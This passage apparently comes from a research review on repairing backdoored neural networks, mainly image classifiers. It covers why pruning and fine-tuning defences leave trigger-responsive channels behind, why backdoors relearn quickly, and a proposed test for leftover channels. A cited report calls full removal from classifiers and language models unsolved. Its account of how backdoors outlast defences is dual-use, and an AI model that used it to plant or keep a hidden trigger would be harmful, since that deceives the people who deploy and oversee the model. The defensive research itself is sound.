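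All the repaired networks share this advantage, so the differences between the repairs are more useful. FST had a notably high coefficient despite its low ASR. Zhu and colleagues suggest that FST breaks the attack mainly by resetting the final layer. If so, the earlier channels still respond to the trigger, but their response no longer leads to the target class.

### Leftovers, missed channels and ordinary weakness

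A general weakness to adversarial inputs explains much of the success of altered triggers on CIFAR-10, but it can't explain the relearning results. Clean networks have the same weakness, yet they reached an ASR of at most 8% after the same brief training.

Redundancy and incomplete identification are harder to tell apart. Lin and colleagues suggest that fine-pruning and perturbation pruning give unstable results because they sometimes fail to locate the backdoor neurons. When that happens, the ASR usually stays high, and the failure is obvious. But a ranking can also identify enough backdoor channels to stop the attack while missing the rest. Some channels then still respond to the trigger but can't carry the attack alone, just as when a defender with a perfect ranking stops pruning early.

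The way Min and colleagues chose the pruning threshold makes it more likely that some of the backdoor survives. For each network, they tried a range of thresholds and reported the one that best combined a low ASR with high clean accuracy. They would have passed over a threshold that removed more of the backdoor if it also lowered accuracy.

Researchers who know the trigger could test whether leftover channels cause the relearning. After pruning has disabled the attack, they could compute TAC again, prune the channels that still respond most to the trigger, and repeat the brief training. If the ASR then rises no faster than in an equally pruned clean network, the leftover channels caused the relearning. If it still rises quickly, the backdoor probably survives in small changes spread over many channels, or in channels that clean classification also uses.

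Accuracy on triggered images can also reveal an effect that the ASR does not capture. After Karayalçin and colleagues removed the backdoor direction from their vision transformers, the attack mostly failed, but the networks correctly classified only 64.7% of triggered images, compared with 82.0% of clean ones. The trigger still caused errors, though seldom the one the attacker wanted. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap to the trigger distorting the image. Testing a clean network on the same triggered images would show how large that part is, and the same test could be used for pruned convolutional networks.

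*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, calls complete removal an unsolved problem. The programme covered image classifiers, language models and other systems, and its research teams found repairs that reduce the threat but don't guarantee that the model is clean. Reese and colleagues add that models can develop similar vulnerabilities without an attacker, by learning shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. A trigger that exploits such a shortcut could work even after a defender has removed every channel the attacker's backdoor used.
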